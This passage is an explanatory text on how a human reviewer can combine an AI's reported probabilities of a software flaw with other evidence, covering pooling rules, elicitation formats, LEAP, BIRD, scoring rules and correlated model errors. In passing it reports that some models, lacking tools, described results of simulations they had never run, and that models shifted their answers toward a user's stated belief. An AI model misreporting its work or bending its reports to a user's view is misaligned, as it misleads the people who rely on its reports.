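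That argument assumes that both parties receive the new evidence. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (Razo and Cohen, 2026) compares this case with the one where only one party receives it, by raising the product of the two opinions to a power α. Setting α = 1/2 gives geometric pooling, and α = 1 gives upco. Evidence with likelihood ratio L that reaches both parties multiplies the pooled odds by L²ᵅ, so it counts once if α = 1/2. Evidence that reaches only one party multiplies them by Lᵅ, so it counts once if α = 1. The second party's opinion leaves the first's unchanged if the two are identical and α = 1/2, or if the second party considers all possibilities equally likely and α = 1.

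Every positive α ranks the individual possibilities in the same order, but the choice of α can change which group of possibilities is likeliest. In an example from Razo and Cohen, the products of two opinions on four possibilities are in the proportions 0.9, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose the first two are flaws in the login module and the last two are flaws in the payment module. The flaw is more likely to be in login when α = 1, by 0.91 to 0.60, but slightly more likely to be in payment when α = 1/2, by 1.10 to 1.05.

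When two people have gathered separate evidence, geometric pooling discards half of it. Pettigrew and Weisberg demonstrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with the same prior over the possible biases. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they pool their updated opinions geometrically, they get the opinion either would have held after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pooled opinion favours the right biases but with too little confidence. Using α = 1 would keep all 200 tosses.

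Pettigrew and Weisberg still see a use for α = 1/2 when the same people pool repeatedly. Suppose one person tosses heads and the other tails, and they pool. Each then tosses tails, and they pool again. With α = 1, the first two tosses count twice, so both end up believing what they would after two heads in six tosses, when they actually got one head in four. Geometric pooling, with α = 1/2, keeps the proportions right however often they pool.

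Pettigrew and Weisberg's amendment has each agent exaggerate their data before pooling, to make up for what pooling loses. It came from a puzzle in computer simulations by the philosopher Igor Douven, in which 50 agents toss a coin privately and then pool their opinions geometrically. Agents who gave a bonus to whichever bias best fitted their own tosses ended up more accurate than agents who used Bayes' rule on those tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain that pooling among 50 agents shrinks the weight of each agent's data to a fiftieth, and the bonus partly makes up for this. Each agent would do better to treat one head as 50 heads and then pool, because the result equals Bayesian updating on everyone's tosses. No method can do better on average, provided that only the opinions after pooling count. In simulations with five agents, where pooling loses less, the best bonus was zero.

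With two parties, the amendment squares each likelihood ratio. In the running example, the warning's ratio goes from 3 to 9 and the AI's from 16 to 256. Starting from base-rate odds of 1:4, the reviewer moves to 9:4 and the AI to 64:1. The product of these odds is 144, and its square root gives the corrected answer of 12:1. But the AI would have to report 98.5% when it believes 80%, and anyone who read that report without knowing about the scheme would be badly misled.

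### Averaging

*Linear pooling* takes an ordinary average of the probabilities, possibly with unequal weights. The reviewer's 43% and the AI's 80% average to 61%.

Averaging is exactly right when the two numbers describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a probability of 0.3 on one reading and 0.8 on the other, and the readings are equally likely, its probability is 0.55. Similarly, a reviewer might have separate probabilities for two versions of a patch and not know which version the developer will release.

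Averaging also works well when both numbers estimate the same long-run rate. If two people have each seen 70 heads in 100 separate tosses of a coin, both should put the probability of heads on the next toss at about 70%. Upco would give 84%, as if each person had a separate clue about that toss. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, for samples of equal size and a broad class of priors, geometrically pooling the two people's opinions about the coin's bias gives the same prediction for the next toss as averaging their predictions. The verifier therefore has to know whether an AI's 80% means "80% of patches like this have a flaw" or "I found signs of a flaw in this one".

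If two parties hold different evidence about the same case, averaging their probabilities can leave doubt about something their combined evidence proves. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine a coin tossed twice. Both people start with a prior of 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed sequence. One then sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails, so together they know the sequence is heads then tails. Averaging their probabilities gives that sequence only 1/3, the same as two heads or two tails, both of which their combined evidence rules out.

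Easwaran and colleagues add that averaging can never produce synergy, meaning a result outside the range of the probabilities being averaged, and that its result depends on the order of consultation. A reviewer who averages their probability equally with that of each of three AIs in turn gives the last AI a weight of 1/2 and the first only 1/8.

An AI that has learned nothing provides a useful test of all these rules. Suppose it reports the base rate of 20% because the patch told it nothing. The reviewer should stay at 43%, but only the corrected rule achieves this:

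| Rule | AI reports 80% | AI reports the base rate, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 61% | 31% |
| Geometric pooling | 63% | 30% |
| Upco | 75% | 16% |
| Upco corrected for a 20% prior | 92% | 43% |

Under plain upco, a report with no information pushes the reviewer below the base rate, despite the warning.

### What the wrong rule costs

Averaging reports of 0.3 and 0.8 gives 0.55, geometric pooling gives 0.57 and upco gives 0.63. Tammet and colleagues measured the losses from such differences by simulating situations in which they knew the correct rule. They used a version of the logarithmic score, which they explain as a bet. A gambler divides their money between the event happening and not happening, in proportion to the pooled probabilities, and bets at even odds. With a probability of 0.8, a stake of 100 becomes 160 if the event happens and 40 if it does not. A loss of one *bit* means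 ending with half as much money as a gambler who knew the correct probability.

These are the average losses in bits per round:

| Situation | Averaging | Geometric pooling | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings of a question, one of them meant | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, prior of 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, both sources double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

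Small losses compound over repeated bets. When upco is right, a gambler who averages has 54% as much money as the best-informed gambler after ten rounds, and about 1/478 as much after a hundred. When averaging is right, a gambler who uses upco loses money and would do better to ignore both reports and always bet on 50%. In another simulation, where the evidence was independent but the prior was 0.3, upco without the correction lost 0.056 bits per round, about a sixth of the growth available.

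Geometric pooling has the smallest worst-case loss in the table, 0.070 bits, so it is a reasonable choice for a verifier who cannot tell these three situations apart. But the ranking depends on which situations the table includes. Geometric pooling would do badly with sources that understate their evidence, because the correct rule there counts each report's log-odds twice, which is four times the weight that geometric pooling gives it.

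Counting correct yes-or-no answers would not reveal any of these losses. Tammet and colleagues prove that all three rules give a probability above 50% exactly when the two reports add up to more than 100%. The rules can disagree at other thresholds. Suppose that checking a patch by hand costs a fifth as much as releasing a flaw, so a check is worthwhile when the probability of a flaw exceeds 20%. With reports of 10% and 35%, averaging gives 22.5% and the reviewer checks the patch, while Upco gives 5.6% and the reviewer releases it. In the simulation with independent evidence and this cost ratio, using a wrong rule raised the avoidable expense from 0.165 to as much as 0.182 per round, where a released flaw costs 1.

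In these simulations, the relation between the sources is known. A verifier using a real AI has to judge it, and the size of the losses would change with the spread of the reports.

### Updating from an expected report

A verifier who cannot say how the AI's evidence relates to their own may still have an idea of what the AI usually reports. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, found a rule for someone who can specify only the average report they expect, μ. If their probability is p and the report is q, the new probability is

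p + λ(q − μ)

λ determines how far the verifier moves for each point by which the report is higher than the verifier expected. Suppose the reviewer is at 43%, expects an average report of 30% for patches with this warning, and uses λ = 0.5. A report of 80% is 50 points higher than expected, so the reviewer moves up 25 points to 68%. This is equivalent to treating the report as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.8.

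The rule has to be a straight line because, before hearing the report, the reviewer's possible new probabilities must average to their present one, p. Otherwise they should already have changed their mind. Genest and Schervish also require, roughly, that the same rule work whatever else is true of the reports, as long as they average μ. Suppose the AI gives only two different reports, one below μ and one above. The reviewer's new probabilities for them can average p only if they lie on a straight line through the point where the report is μ and the probability is p. Since this must hold for every such pair, the whole rule is a straight line through that point, with slope λ.

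If the reviewer expects the AI's average report to equal their own probability, the rule becomes ordinary linear pooling with weight λ on the AI. *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (Romeijn, 2020) works out this case in detail. A reviewer whose own probability is 43% but who expects the AI to report 30% is incoherent if they average the two equally, because they expect to move down to 36.5% on average before seeing the report. The offset in Genest and Schervish's formula prevents this. With the offset, a report of 80% moves the reviewer to 68%, whereas equal averaging would give 61%.

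The argument does not fix the value of λ. Romeijn notes that in the Bayesian version of linear pooling, the weight is the slope of a regression of the claim's truth on the report. This slope measures how much the share of true claims rises as the report rises, among cases where the verifier's own evidence is the same. In an invented record of 280 patches with the tool's warning, 120 had a flaw. The AI reported 80% on 80 patches, of which 54 had a flaw, and 10% on the other 200, of which 66 did. The average report is 30%. Between the lower and the higher report, the share with a flaw rises from 33% to 67.5%, which is 34.5 points for a 70-point difference in the report, so λ is 0.49. With only two possible reports, the reviewer could take the 67.5% for patches with an 80% report directly from the record. The regression line is more useful when the AI uses many different numbers and the record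 holds few cases of each.

Without a record, λ has to come from the reviewer's judgement of the AI. Romeijn suggests imagining that the other party is firmly convinced one way or the other, then asking how probable it is that they will report the claim false if it is true, and how probable it is that they will report it true if it is false. λ is 1 minus the sum of the two answers, so answers of 28% and 21% give 0.51. This shortcut replaces a vague question about trust with two questions about errors, but it assumes that the expected report equals the reviewer's own probability. A reviewer who expects a report of 30% but believes 43% cannot use it unchanged.

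The straight line handles extreme reports poorly. With the reviewer's numbers, a report of 100% raises the probability only to 78%, and a report of 0% lowers it only to 28%. Raising λ above 0.82 would push the probability after a 100% report past 100%. The rule therefore suits an AI that gives rough impressions much better than one that sometimes proves the flaw exists by finding a working exploit. For reports that are conditionally independent, Genest and Schervish derive a multiplying formula instead.

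### When to adopt the AI's number

The simplest response to a report of 80% is to believe 80%. This is correct if the AI started from the reviewer's prior, had all the reviewer's evidence as well as its own, and reasoned correctly. Its 80% then already accounts for the warning, so the reviewer has nothing to add. In the first table of this section, an AI that started at the reviewer's own 43% likewise brought the reviewer to exactly 80%.

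Good calibration is not enough. Suppose the AI is perfectly calibrated, so that 80 of every 100 patches to which it gives 80% have a flaw. It began at the base rate and has not seen the tool's output, and its evidence is conditionally independent of the warning. The tool still flags 60% of flawed patches and 20% of sound ones, which gives these counts:

| Patches given 80% by the AI | Flawed | Sound | Share flawed |
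|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool's warning | 48 | 4 | 92% |
| Without the warning | 32 | 16 | 67% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A reviewer who adopts the AI's number is 12 points too low when the tool gives a warning and 13 points too high when it doesn't. Calibration determines only the bottom row, and different counts in the rows above could add up to the same total. If the AI's evidence overlapped with the tool's, the share in the top row could be 80% or lower.

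Deference also fails when there are two experts. Suppose two AIs each know everything the reviewer knows and something more. If the reviewer hears only one AI's number, they should adopt it. But if one AI has proved that there is no flaw and reports 0%, while the other reports 50%, the reviewer should end at 0%, and any average that gives the second AI some weight will be higher. Romeijn reports the general result that averaging is compatible with deferring to each expert only if the experts always agree.

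Romeijn also describes an odd result that Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera found in 1995. If experts share the decision maker's prior and only the experts then collect evidence, a linear pool must give the decision maker's own opinion a weight of zero or less. The corrected form of upco also gives the shared prior a negative weight. In log-odds, it adds the two reports and subtracts the prior, which would otherwise be counted twice.

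A reviewer who wants to defer to the AI can do better by asking it how probable a flaw is given both its own evidence and the tool's warning. If the AI had not used the warning and gives it the same ratio of 3, its odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1 and it reports 92%. If its 80% already included the warning, it reports 80% again. Either way, the reviewer can adopt the answer without knowing whether the earlier 80% included the warning, but now depends on the AI to weigh the warning correctly and to recognise whether it has already counted it.

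## Getting likelihoods and probabilities from language models

The rules so far all start from a number the AI has already reported. A language model's number depends heavily on how the verifier asks for it. The same model can give the same patch different probabilities when asked different questions, and some formats produce numbers that no formula can use.

### Ways of asking

A language model writes by giving every possible next word or word fragment (a *token*) a probability and then choosing one. A reviewer can ask whether a patch has a flaw and compare the probabilities the model gives "yes" and "no". This *token probability* measures how the model would continue a text, so it depends on wording as well as evidence. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) describes a case in which a prior and five pieces of evidence together gave one of three possible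 states a probability of 94%. But two phrases in the prompt, read literally, fit a different state, and such phrases can raise the token probability of the state they fit regardless of what the evidence as a whole supports. Providers also do not always reveal token probabilities.

Asking for a percentage works with any model, but the answers are often coarse. In *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1 model was asked about four possible sites for a charging station. Each site had different conditions, but o1 gave only two probabilities, each to two sites. Stated percentages can also be far too high. In *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), GPT-4o's stated confidence on arithmetic word problems averaged 92%, but it got only 24% of them right.

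A reviewer can instead ask the same question many times. Counting the "yes" answers measures how consistently the model answers, which may have little to do with how likely a flaw is. A model that always names the more likely option would say "flaw" ten times out of ten for a patch it considers 60% likely to have one. Averaging stated percentages removes random variation but leaves any error the answers share. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reports that repeated judgements of one event vary most when their average is in the middle of the range, as they do in humans. In *From Drift to Coherence*, beliefs drifted during the first rounds of resampling before settling. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tested asking for several estimates in one answer, such as a list of weighted candidates or a starting estimate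 followed by a final one, and found that this does not reliably correct errors either.

With graded labels, the model picks a phrase from a fixed list and the verifier decides what number it stands for. Feng and colleagues used seven labels, from "very unlikely" (0%) through "neutral" (50%) to "very likely" (100%). The model doesn't have to be more precise than it can be, but the result then depends on the numbers the verifier assigns. Using 0% and 100% would be a serious problem in a multiplication, because no later evidence could change them.

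The format closest to Bayes' rule is to ask the model separately how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. When either answer is small, a small error in it can change the likelihood ratio by a large factor. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and that one of them has performed surgery. In 99–100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which is sensible as a rounded figure but makes the likelihood ratio infinite. If 60% of doctors perform surgery, an answer of 1% would have given a ratio of 60, and an answer of 0.1% a ratio of 600.

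The order of the questions also affected the answers. When Claude had to state the likelihoods first, all 210 of its final probabilities were 100%. When it stated them last, the median final probability was 95%.

### LEAP: one piece of evidence at a time

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built LEAP, a forecasting system that uses labels instead of exact likelihoods. An AI agent first collects pieces of evidence from the web. LEAP then works in four steps.

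1. It sets a prior. If the quantity has a reliable history, such as a share price, the prior comes from that. Otherwise a model that sees none of the evidence supplies one, or LEAP uses a neutral prior.
2. It sends each piece of evidence to the model in a separate call. The model sees the question and that one item, and labels how far the item supports or opposes each answer. It also names the item's original source, so that LEAP can keep only one item per source.
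3. A fixed table turns the labels into likelihoods. For questions where several options may be true, strong support for an option means a probability of about 0.85 for the evidence if the option is true and 0.15 if it is false, a ratio of 5.7. LEAP repeats each call up to ten times and moves the ratio towards 1 if the labels disagree.
4. It multiplies the prior odds by the ratios, with weights for the type of evidence. No model takes part in this step.

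Suppose the reviewer applied this to a patch with a 20% base rate. The model finds that a suspicious function call and an old bug report each strongly support a flaw, and that a set of passed security tests strongly opposes one. With full weights, the odds are

1:4 × 5.7 × 5.7 × 1/5.7 = 1.4:1

or 59%. Without the tests the answer would be 89%, so the tests account for a drop of 30 points. LEAP reports this kind of contribution for every item, and anyone can reproduce it by repeating the multiplication.

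Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a baseline in which the same model reads all the same evidence in a single prompt and gives a forecast. They used 347 questions, 157 from a forecasting benchmark and the rest from two web-research benchmarks, whose questions they had mostly converted to multiple choice. LEAP raised accuracy for all five models tested, by 1.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 8.2 points (Grok 4.20 Fast), and raised the forecasting benchmark's composite score by 3.6 to 18.1 points. The Brier score improved clearly for three models and was very slightly worse for the other two. When four other agent systems had collected the evidence, the average Brier score fell from 0.48 to 0.32.

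To find out which parts mattered, they ran variants on 60 of the questions with GPT-5.4 mini. *Calibration error* here is the average gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was right.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Single prompt, given LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Linear pooling instead of multiplying | 0.239 | 0.112 |
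| LEAP without its prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated calls | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The prior matters most, since LEAP without it does worse than a single prompt. Giving the single prompt the same prior closes less than a third of its gap to LEAP in Brier score, so treating the evidence separately also helps. The exact strengths in the table of labels matter surprisingly little. Halving the weight of all the evidence gave a Brier score of 0.217, and doubling it gave 0.214. This is encouraging for graded labels, although 60 questions and one model are a small basis for ranking the variants.

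Reading each item alone prevents one striking document from affecting how the others are interpreted. But the model then can't account for one item undermining another, such as a note that the bug report was about a different module. LEAP also doesn't guarantee that evidence counts only once. In a published example, it forecast the next daily high of Apple's share price from a prior based on the last seven daily highs. The previous day's high was also used as a piece of evidence, with about a fifth of the final weight, so it appears to have counted twice. LEAP made this repetition visible, which the single prompt could not do. LEAP's central forecast was $250.16, the single prompt's was $249.00 and the true figure was $249.41.

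### BIRD: fitting a model to many rough judgements

Feng and colleagues also use a language model's judgements in a Bayesian model, but they ask it how probable the claim is instead of how strong the evidence is. Their system, BIRD, first has the language model list factors that might affect a decision, such as how busy a road is and how good the power supply is for a charging station. BIRD then generates 128 random combinations of values for all the factors, and the language model gives each combination one of the seven labels.

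From these labels, BIRD works out a probability for each value of each factor. It assumes that the factors combine as

P(claim | all factors) = p₁p₂…pₙ / (p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ))

and adjusts the p's until the formula matches the labels as closely as possible. This is the upco rule for more than two probabilities, with the same built-in prior of 50%. If "busy road" has a p of 0.7 and "good power supply" one of 0.6, a site with both gets 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 78%. For a new case, the model only has to recognise which factor values the description implies, and BIRD averages over any factors that the description leaves open.

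Because each p draws on many labels, one odd judgement has little effect, and even labels of 0% and 100% are harmless. BIRD's probabilities agreed with human judgements on 30% more cases than the model's direct estimates did. But agreement with humans is weaker evidence than LEAP's scores against known answers, and BIRD's formula treats related factors as independent.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

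Bayes' rule determines the final probability from a prior and two likelihoods, so if a model states all four numbers, we can check whether they are consistent. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) tested six models this way on how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether they were acceptable in a given culture. The root-mean-square difference between the final probability a model stated and the one implied by its other answers was about 30 percentage points, ranging from 20 for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B.

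The format of the question made a large difference. Atwell and colleagues also asked models how many times out of ten they would call the claim true, which takes less compute than asking ten times. GPT-4o mini's gap rose to 42 points with this format, compared with 25 when the researchers asked for a percentage five times.

They also added a sentence to the prompt in which the user said they believed the claim. This multiplied the odds the model gave by about 1.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.5 for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 for the smallest Llama model. For GPT-4o mini, most of the effect also appeared when the prompt attributed the belief to someone else, so the model may have treated the belief partly as evidence. Either way, if a reviewer tells the AI what they suspect, the report partly reflects that suspicion, and the reviewer counts it twice when combining the report with their own evidence.

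Kim and colleagues tested how confidence responds to different kinds of evidence. When GPT-3.5 received passages from unrelated science questions, its average confidence fell from 85% to 71%, although irrelevant evidence should not change it. When it received false steps for arithmetic problems, its confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Supporting passages did raise confidence in every test. Explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or bad reasoning tended to raise token and sampled confidence, but had no significant effect on stated confidence.

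These were mostly small or old models, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models are more coherent, at least before the training that turns them into assistants. Incoherence also doesn't show that a model is misreporting its beliefs, because a decision maker can genuinely hold beliefs that don't obey the rules of probability (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026).

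Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a model that already favours one answer receives a different one from a tool or a user. They ran more than ten million trials with twelve models. In their account, the odds between the model's own answer and the suggested one become

new odds = (old odds)ʷ × effect of the suggestion

A Bayesian has w = 1. On arithmetic problems, every model measured had a w between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model favours the right answer by 9:1, and a tool's suggestion is 4:1 evidence for a wrong one. The correct odds are then 9:4 in favour of the right answer. With w = 0.4, the 9 shrinks to 9^0.4 ≈ 2.4, so the odds become 2.4:4 and the model switches to the wrong answer.

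Models also failed to use checks they could perform. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it still adopted it in 93–100% of cases when they had to give an answer themselves. This is a serious problem for a reviewer who shows the AI the scanning tool's warning and asks for a probability that takes it into account. The reviewer would be safer asking about the patch without mentioning the warning and then, if the evidence is separate, doing the multiplication themselves.

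*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports more favourable results when related questions are asked in a single chat. The paper tests for *Dutch books*, sets of bets at the model's stated probabilities that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives 60% and 50% to two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, betting on both at those probabilities costs 1.10 and returns 1. When questions about related events were asked in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and rule of probability tested. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. LEAP loses this advantage because it uses separate calls. Its formula makes the final probabilities coherent, but can't ensure that the model uses "strong support" consistently across calls.

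Filbry and colleagues then gave models an invented world of eight protein classes, with the prior and the exact probabilities of every experimental result. When the models had to answer immediately, they assigned the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a correct Bayesian calculation that chose its own experiments. When they could reason first, the newer models came close to the exact answer. A harder version required simulation, and models without tools reported results from simulations they had not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the Bayesian calculation once it could run Python code.

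### Likelihoods or final probabilities?

The tests with proteins show that current models can apply Bayes' rule when they are given the likelihoods. A reviewer with a patch is not given them, and the hard part is judging how much more often a suspicious function call occurs in flawed code than in sound code. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that models often got better results on practical tasks by updating with what looked like a learned rule of thumb than by exact Bayesian calculation from their own stated numbers. This suggests that those numbers were wrong, in which case applying Bayes' rule to them correctly is not enough.

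So stated likelihoods are not generally more accurate than stated final probabilities, and exact percentages for rare evidence are especially fragile. Likelihoods are still more useful to a verifier who has other evidence, because the verifier can multiply by them without first dividing out the model's starting probability. LEAP's results favour rough labels for the strength of each item, with a limit on the strength of any one label. A verifier who has only a final probability should ask for the model's starting probability in the same chat, where the two answers are more likely to be consistent. A verifier with no other evidence can just ask a good reasoning model for its final probability.

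### Paying for what a report adds

Atwell and colleagues reduced inconsistency by training a small model to give final probabilities that matched its earlier priors and likelihoods. This rewards the model for agreeing with its earlier numbers even if they were wrong, but a reward for informing the verifier has to depend on the truth.

The *logarithmic market scoring rule*, which the economist Robin Hanson devised for prediction markets, does this by comparing the probability of what turned out to be true before and after a report:

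reward = ln P_after(truth) − ln P_before(truth)

Suppose the reviewer puts the probability of a flaw at 43% and will adopt whatever probability the AI reports. The AI knows about the tool's warning and believes the probability is 60%. If it reports 60%, its reward is ln(0.60/0.43) = 0.34 if there is a flaw and −0.36 if there isn't. Given its belief, its expected reward is 0.059, the same as the improvement in the average logarithmic score that the full model of the report achieved. If it exaggerates to 75%, its expected reward is only 0.005, and if it repeats the reviewer's 43%, its reward is zero.

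Honesty is best because the AI can't affect the second term, and the first is an ordinary proper scoring rule. For an honest report q on a claim that had probability p, the expected reward is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is positive unless q equals p.

This changes if the reviewer combines the report with their own probability instead of adopting it. The AI then does best by reporting whatever moves the reviewer to 60%. If the reviewer multiplies their odds by the reported likelihood ratio, the AI would report 2, which is correct and accounts for the overlap with the tool. But if the reviewer uses geometric pooling, the AI would report 75%, because the square root of 3:4 × 3:1 is 3:2, the odds for 60%. The reward depends on how much the report improves the reviewer's final probability, so it requires a literally honest report only when the reviewer adopts that report.

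The truth also has to become known. This is easy for an election but harder for a patch, because someone may find a flaw years later, and nobody may ever establish that there was none. Reports also have to arrive one at a time. If two AIs have found the same suspicious call, the first to report it earns the reward for the whole improvement and the second earns nothing. If they report together, the formula can't divide the reward, because either report alone would produce the whole improvement and adding the other would change nothing.

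### Evidence markets

A market that pays only for probabilities gives traders no reason to reveal what lies behind them. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, extend Hanson's rule to pay for evidence as well. Each score has a multiplier β, which falls as the quality of the evidence in the market rises:

reward = β_after × ln P_after(truth) − β_before × ln P_before(truth)

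Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so lowering β brings a gain even if the probability stays the same. Suppose the market probability of a flaw is 60%, and someone submits a test result that lowers β from 1 to 0.9. They earn 0.1 × −ln 0.60 = 0.05 if there is a flaw and 0.1 × −ln 0.40 = 0.09 if there isn't, so they can't lose. The average gain is largest when the market is most uncertain, and at 99% the same submission would earn only about 0.006 on average. A trader with a hunch but no evidence can still bet on a probability as before.

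If a claim's truth is determined outside the market, a trader's best strategy is to report the probability they actually believe and submit all their evidence. The market's total payout is limited. For a claim that starts at 50%, the limit is the initial β times ln 2 (about 0.69). But the market pays for the measured quality of evidence, whether or not that evidence changes anyone's mind, so someone has to judge the quality. Hossain and colleagues propose using a language model as the judge and letting traders stake money to dispute its decisions. A verifier would then depend on another AI's judgement, though about evidence that others can inspect.

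Hossain and colleagues also use a market to settle questions whose true answers never become known, such as which of two language models is better at some task. Traders submit test questions with answers, and once enough have arrived, the market picks a winner at random, favouring the model that answered more of them correctly. The randomness limits what anyone can gain by withholding evidence. At a moderate "temperature" setting of 1, someone who holds 10 of 100 questions can shift the chance of either outcome by at most five points. But at that setting, a model that gets 90% of the questions right beats one that gets 60% right only 57% of the time, so the test questions are a much better guide than the market's verdict.

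## Reports that share evidence with each other or with the verifier

Multiplying likelihood ratios counts a piece of evidence once for every ratio that includes it. In the running example, if the AI's ratio of 4 already includes the tool's warning, which has a ratio of 3, the AI's own finding has a ratio of only 4/3. That finding raises the reviewer's odds, which already include the warning, from 3:4 to 1:1, or 50%. Multiplying by the full 4 would give 75%, because it would count the warning twice, as a factor of 9 instead of 3.

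### Dividing out the shared part

Let C be the evidence that two parties share, and let A and B be what each has in addition. If L stands for the likelihood ratio of some evidence, the ratio for everything together is

L(A, B, C) = L(A, C) × L(B, C) / L(C)

This holds if A gives no information about B once C and whether the claim is true are fixed. Then P(A, B, C) = P(A, C) × P(B, C) / P(C), both when the claim is true and when it is false. So the verifier multiplies the ratios for (A, C) and (B, C) and divides by the ratio for C.

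The corrected form of upco is the same formula with a shared prior in place of the shared evidence.

Double counting exaggerates the shared evidence whether that evidence raises or lowers the odds. Suppose the reviewer has no warning but knows that the patch passed some security tests, which multiplies the base-rate odds of 1:4 by 1/3 and lowers them to 1:12. If the AI's reported factor of 4 already includes the tests, its own finding must contribute a factor of 12, and the correct odds are again 1:1, or 50%. A reviewer who multiplies 1:12 by 4 gets 25% and underestimates the danger.

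To make the correction, the reviewer has to know what the AI used and how much weight the AI gave it, and an unexplained report reveals neither. If the AI treated the warning as worth 2 instead of 3, its own finding is worth 4/2 = 2, and the reviewer should end at 60% instead of 50%. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) points out that to work out what all the data together imply, one generally needs the parties' priors, their likelihoods and any dependencies between them, as well as their final opinions. LEAP could keep one item per source only because it handled the items themselves.

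With three or more reports, knowing how much evidence each pair shares is not enough to combine them correctly. Suppose every piece of evidence is independent of the others and worth 3. Each of three AIs has two pieces and reports 9, and any two of the AIs have exactly one piece in common. If all three share the same piece, there are four pieces in all, worth 81 together. If each pair shares a different piece, there are only three, worth 27. The product of the reports is 729 in both cases. Tammet and colleagues describe the same problem in automated reasoning, where several proofs of a conclusion may depend on the same uncertain premises. They address it by keeping a list of the premises behind each proof.

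### The effective number of similar reports

A verifier who consults ten AIs can seldom list what each one used, but may be able to estimate how similar their judgements are. Suppose each AI receives a signal that averages +m for flawed patches and −m for sound ones, plus normally distributed noise with variance v. Any two AIs' noise has correlation ρ. The average of n signals then has variance

(nv + n(n − 1)ρv) / n² = v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

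The average of k independent signals would have variance v/k. The two are equal when

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This k is the *effective number* of reports. Because the signals are all alike, their average contains all their information about the flaw, so n correlated signals are exactly as informative as k independent ones. To combine the reports, the verifier adds the logarithms of the ratios and divides the sum by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

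Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5 = 1.8 independent reports. If each has a likelihood ratio of 4, their combined ratio is about 12, which raises the reviewer's probability from 43% to 90%. Multiplying all ten ratios would give more than a million.

| Correlation | Ten reports count as | Limit for any number of reports | Ten reports of 4 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | 1,048,576 |
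| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 1,475 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 5.4 |

As the number of AIs with correlation ρ grows, their combined evidence approaches that of 1/ρ independent AIs, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand AIs provide less evidence than two independent ones. For two parties who both start at 50%, the formula gives upco when ρ = 0 and geometric pooling when ρ = 1.

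Correlation between two AIs' reports reduces the value of the second report only when their errors are correlated. Two good AIs agree mostly because both are right, and this agreement does not make the second report less valuable.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On another leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after allowing for shared companies, designs and sizes.

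Voting adds little when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another in one task and which of two answers was better in a second. *SynthAVE* (2026) used the formula for 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for online products. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, which the formula can also convert into an effective number.

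| Task | Reports | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Which of two answers is better | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

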